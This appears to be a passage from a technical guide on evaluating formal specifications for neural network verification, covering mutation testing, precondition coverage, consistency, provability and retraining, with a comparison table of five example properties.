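Software engineers judge a set of tests by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. They call the faulty copies mutants. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) use the same idea to judge formal specifications. One example program should return every item that two lists share. When they deleted the lines that add items to the result, the program always returned an empty list, yet the proof still succeeded. The specification required every returned item to be in both lists but didn't require the program to return every shared item.

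Amaral and colleagues tried the tool, which plants 40 kinds of fault, on 794 programs. They examined 284 surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications. Many surviving mutants don't indicate a weak specification, because a change to the code may not affect the program's behaviour. They also describe an earlier tool, IronSpec, that strengthens the specification instead of changing the program. If the program still passes, the original specification may have been too weak. IronSpec found two faults this way in 14 pieces of code.

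To apply the idea to a network, engineers make damaged copies, called mutants, of a network they have good reason to trust. They might swap two output labels, reverse the sign of an input, add a fixed amount to the output, or retrain on wrong labels. Then they run the verifier on each mutant. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and Ničković, 2023) gives rules, written for judging tests, that are also useful for counting how many mutants the property catches. A mutant counts only if its fault could affect the property, and it counts as caught only if it violates that property.

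Two simple faults are enough to show what robustness and fairness miss:

- Swap the outputs for "3" and "8" in a digit classifier. It now misreads every 3 and 8 that it used to read correctly, but the distance between the scores for any two images is the same as before. Every proof of standard robustness still holds.
- Reverse every decision of a credit model, so that it approves the applicants it used to reject. Any two applicants who used to get the same decision still do, so the model is exactly as individually fair as it was.

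In less extreme cases, engineers need to score the property. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they make 50 damaged copies of the network that estimates a bearing's remaining life, and tests on held-out bearings show that 30 of these copies would leave a worn bearing in the aircraft. Monotonicity fails for 12 of those 30 and for 5 of the other 20. Checking monotonicity therefore catches only 40% of the dangerous copies, so engineers need other properties too. They also need to examine the 5 violations among the other copies, because either the held-out bearings didn't expose the fault or the property is too strict.

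### Count the inputs it covers

In this invented example, an airline has 2,000 sensor histories, each from a different bearing, that nobody used to train the network or write the property. The property is an expert's rule that limits the network's estimate of a bearing's life when all the readings fall within certain ranges. The airline counts how many histories fall within those ranges, and how many of those are in the parts of that region where the verifier finished its proof.

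| Condition of the bearing | Histories | Meet the precondition | Meet it and have a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn but healthy | 1,600 | 1,440 (90%) | 1,220 (76%) |
| New | 300 | 48 (16%) | 34 (11%) |
| Close to failure | 100 | 12 (12%) | 6 (6%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,500 (75%) | 1,260 (63%) |

The overall coverage is 75%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But the airline mainly wants protection against bearings close to failure, and the rule covers only 12 of those 100. With so few cases, the true share could be from 7% to 20%. There is a proof for only 6% of these bearings. The airline should report that figure next to the 75%, or write another rule for readings that indicate heavy wear.

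Chaudhary and colleagues compared the video streaming and congestion control properties from the 2023 verification competition with recorded behaviour of the older algorithms, including more than 100,000 observations for video alone. None of the observations met the precondition of any property. Another set of expert rules, written in 2021 to describe extreme situations, covered between 1% and 9% of the video observations.

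Low coverage isn't always a fault. A rule about emergencies should apply rarely, and the braking rule says nothing about a car with 200 metres of clear road ahead. In such cases, the useful figure is the share of dangerous situations that the rule covers. Property 3 looks poor even so. Its five intervals fill about one part in 40 million of the networks' full input range, and at equal altitude they contain only encounters that are already too late to resolve. (The share of the input range is not the share of real flights, which would take flight data to measure.)

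### Check that one network could have all the properties

Rozier recommends three checks on any specification before engineers use it: whether some behaviour satisfies it, whether some behaviour violates it, and whether some behaviour satisfies all of the system's specifications together. A stronger check, called realizability, is whether a system could meet all the specifications whatever its environment does. This takes a great deal of computing for systems that act over time. For a network without memory and properties of single inputs, engineers only need to check that any input meeting several preconditions has at least one output that satisfies all the corresponding postconditions.

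Two rules that each sound right can fail this check by contradicting each other. Suppose one expert writes that a bearing vibrating above 8 mm/s has at most 100 hours left, and another writes that a bearing with less than 20 hours of use has at least 1,000 hours left. A new bearing that vibrates at 9 mm/s falls under both rules, and no estimate satisfies both. Engineers who miss the conflict could spend weeks retraining a network to satisfy them.

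Robustness properties can contradict each other in the same way. If two photographs with different labels are at most 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both and would have to be assigned both labels. When the robustness radius ε is 8/255, engineers should therefore look for differently labelled pairs at most 16/255 apart.

Geng and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their activation patterns. With the threshold at 1.00, for any two digits, they could construct an input that followed both patterns, so at least one of the two patterns did not guarantee its digit. With the threshold at 0.99, they proved that no input follows the patterns of two different digits.

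It is harder to establish whether a property is compatible with accuracy. Engineers can set a minimum accuracy in advance, train a network for the property and see whether it achieves both. If it does, the property is compatible with that accuracy, but a failure may only mean that the training was poor. The exception is when a calculation shows that the two goals conflict, as it does for equal approval rates and equal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

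### Run it on the real network, then retrain

For the provability test, engineers run the verifier on the exact file they will deploy, set a time limit and count how many problems it settles, either by proving the property or by finding a violation. Chaudhary and colleagues checked 30 properties on three versions of Pensieve, with ten minutes for each problem. The verifier proved 8, refuted 70 and timed out on 12, so it settled 78 of 90. For the Aurora property, it timed out on all three networks.

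The test fails if most problems time out, or if the verifier succeeds only on a smaller stand-in for the real network. Refaeli and colleagues note that industrial models are often larger than the wildfire detectors they verified. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify.

Refaeli and colleagues treat a timeout as a reason to adjust the solver or the range of inputs. Narrowing the range is reasonable, but it can exclude the inputs that matter without anyone noticing, so engineers should measure coverage again afterwards.

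To test whether a property still holds after retraining, engineers retrain the network several times, from different random starting weights and with newer data, and try to prove the property for each version. If it holds for some versions and fails for others, the training method doesn't reliably produce it, and each new version needs its own proof.

Some properties stop making sense after a network is retrained. An activation pattern might require unit 12 to be on, but unit 12 may respond to something else after retraining, so engineers have to mine a new pattern. The Pensieve properties refer to seconds of stored video and download times, which mean the same thing for every network, so Chaudhary and colleagues could use the same 30 properties for all three versions. Reusing a property also saves the part of the work that Rozier found most demanding.

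### Five properties, eight tests

The verdicts in the next table are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. In the table, pixel robustness requires the correct label, and individual fairness compares applicants who differ only in the protected attribute.

| Test | Pixel robustness of an image classifier | Individual fairness of a credit model | ACAS Xu Property 3 | Monotonicity of the remaining-life network | safeNLP boxes |
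|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Partly: only if small pixel changes cause real harm | Partly: stops direct use of the attribute, but not use of a postcode | Fail: a near collision follows any advisory at equal altitude | Partly: estimates can't rise with wear, but can all be too high | Partly: helps a chatbot admit that it is a machine |
| Validity | Partly: fails if the true label changes within the radius | Pass, unless the attribute should affect the decision | Pass | Partly: doubtful for new bearings | Partly: some boxes may contain sentences with another meaning |
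| Non-triviality | Pass: no constant suits every label | Fail: rejecting everyone passes | Fail: "strong left" always passes | Fail: any constant passes | Fail: "yes" always passes |
| Discrimination | Pass: catches swapped labels | Fail: misses reversed decisions | Partly: misses swapped left and right turns | Partly: misses a fixed excess | Partly: misses a bias towards "yes" |
| Coverage | Fail: 0% of unseen digits at radius 0.2 | Pass: every admissible application | Fail: a tiny region, reached too late | Partly: usually only near recorded histories | Partly: 29% of new medical rewordings and 48% of robot ones |
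| Compatibility | Partly: large radii cost much accuracy | Pass | Pass: 42 networks have it | Probably pass | Pass: training for it cost 1 point of accuracy |
| Provability | Partly: depends on the network | Partly: the verifier must compare two copies | Pass | Probably pass on small networks | Pass: one tool settled all 1,080 |
| Survival of retraining | Formula survives | Formula survives | Formula survives | Formula survives, unless the sensors change | Survives a new classifier, but not a new embedding network |

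The last row covers only whether the property keeps its meaning, because nobody has reported repeated retraining for these five. There is little evidence on whether the property can be proved for the remaining-life network. Kaulen and colleagues list at least four tools that attempted its benchmark in 2025, as well as the ACAS Xu and safeNLP benchmarks, but attempting a benchmark doesn't show that a tool proved the property.

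### When the tests disagree

Passes on these tests shouldn't be added up, because passing the others doesn't make up for a property being irrelevant. Property 3 passes the tests for validity, compatibility and provability, and its formula still applies after retraining, but it doesn't keep two aircraft apart. An owner who wants that result gains nothing from the four passes.

Pixel robustness shows how the choice of tests can favour a generic property. A computer can measure non-triviality, discrimination and provability with little help, and pixel robustness does fairly well on all three. Testing relevance, and much of validity, requires people who know the system. A team that runs only the automatic tests will tend to choose properties that are easy to prove but only weakly related to any harm. Testing relevance first takes an afternoon and may save months of work on the wrong property.

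Widening a property's precondition increases its coverage but lowers its validity, because it takes in more exceptions. On the mobile-connection data, the experts' rules covered 41% of cases and were wrong in 10% of those. The properties that AutoSpec generated covered almost every case but were wrong in 28%. Jin and colleagues combine the two measures into a single score, which is 84% for AutoSpec and 54% for the experts' rules. That ranking suits someone who wants a broad description of the data. An engineer who plans to retrain a network whenever it breaks a rule might prefer the experts' rules, since retraining on a wrong rule introduces a mistake into the network.

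A property that discriminates well may not survive retraining. Equivalence to the current network, for example, discriminates very well because almost any serious damage will violate it. But a retrained version that corrects the current network's mistakes also violates it. The owner could keep the property for compression, which should preserve the network's behavior, and drop it for retraining, which is meant to change that behavior.
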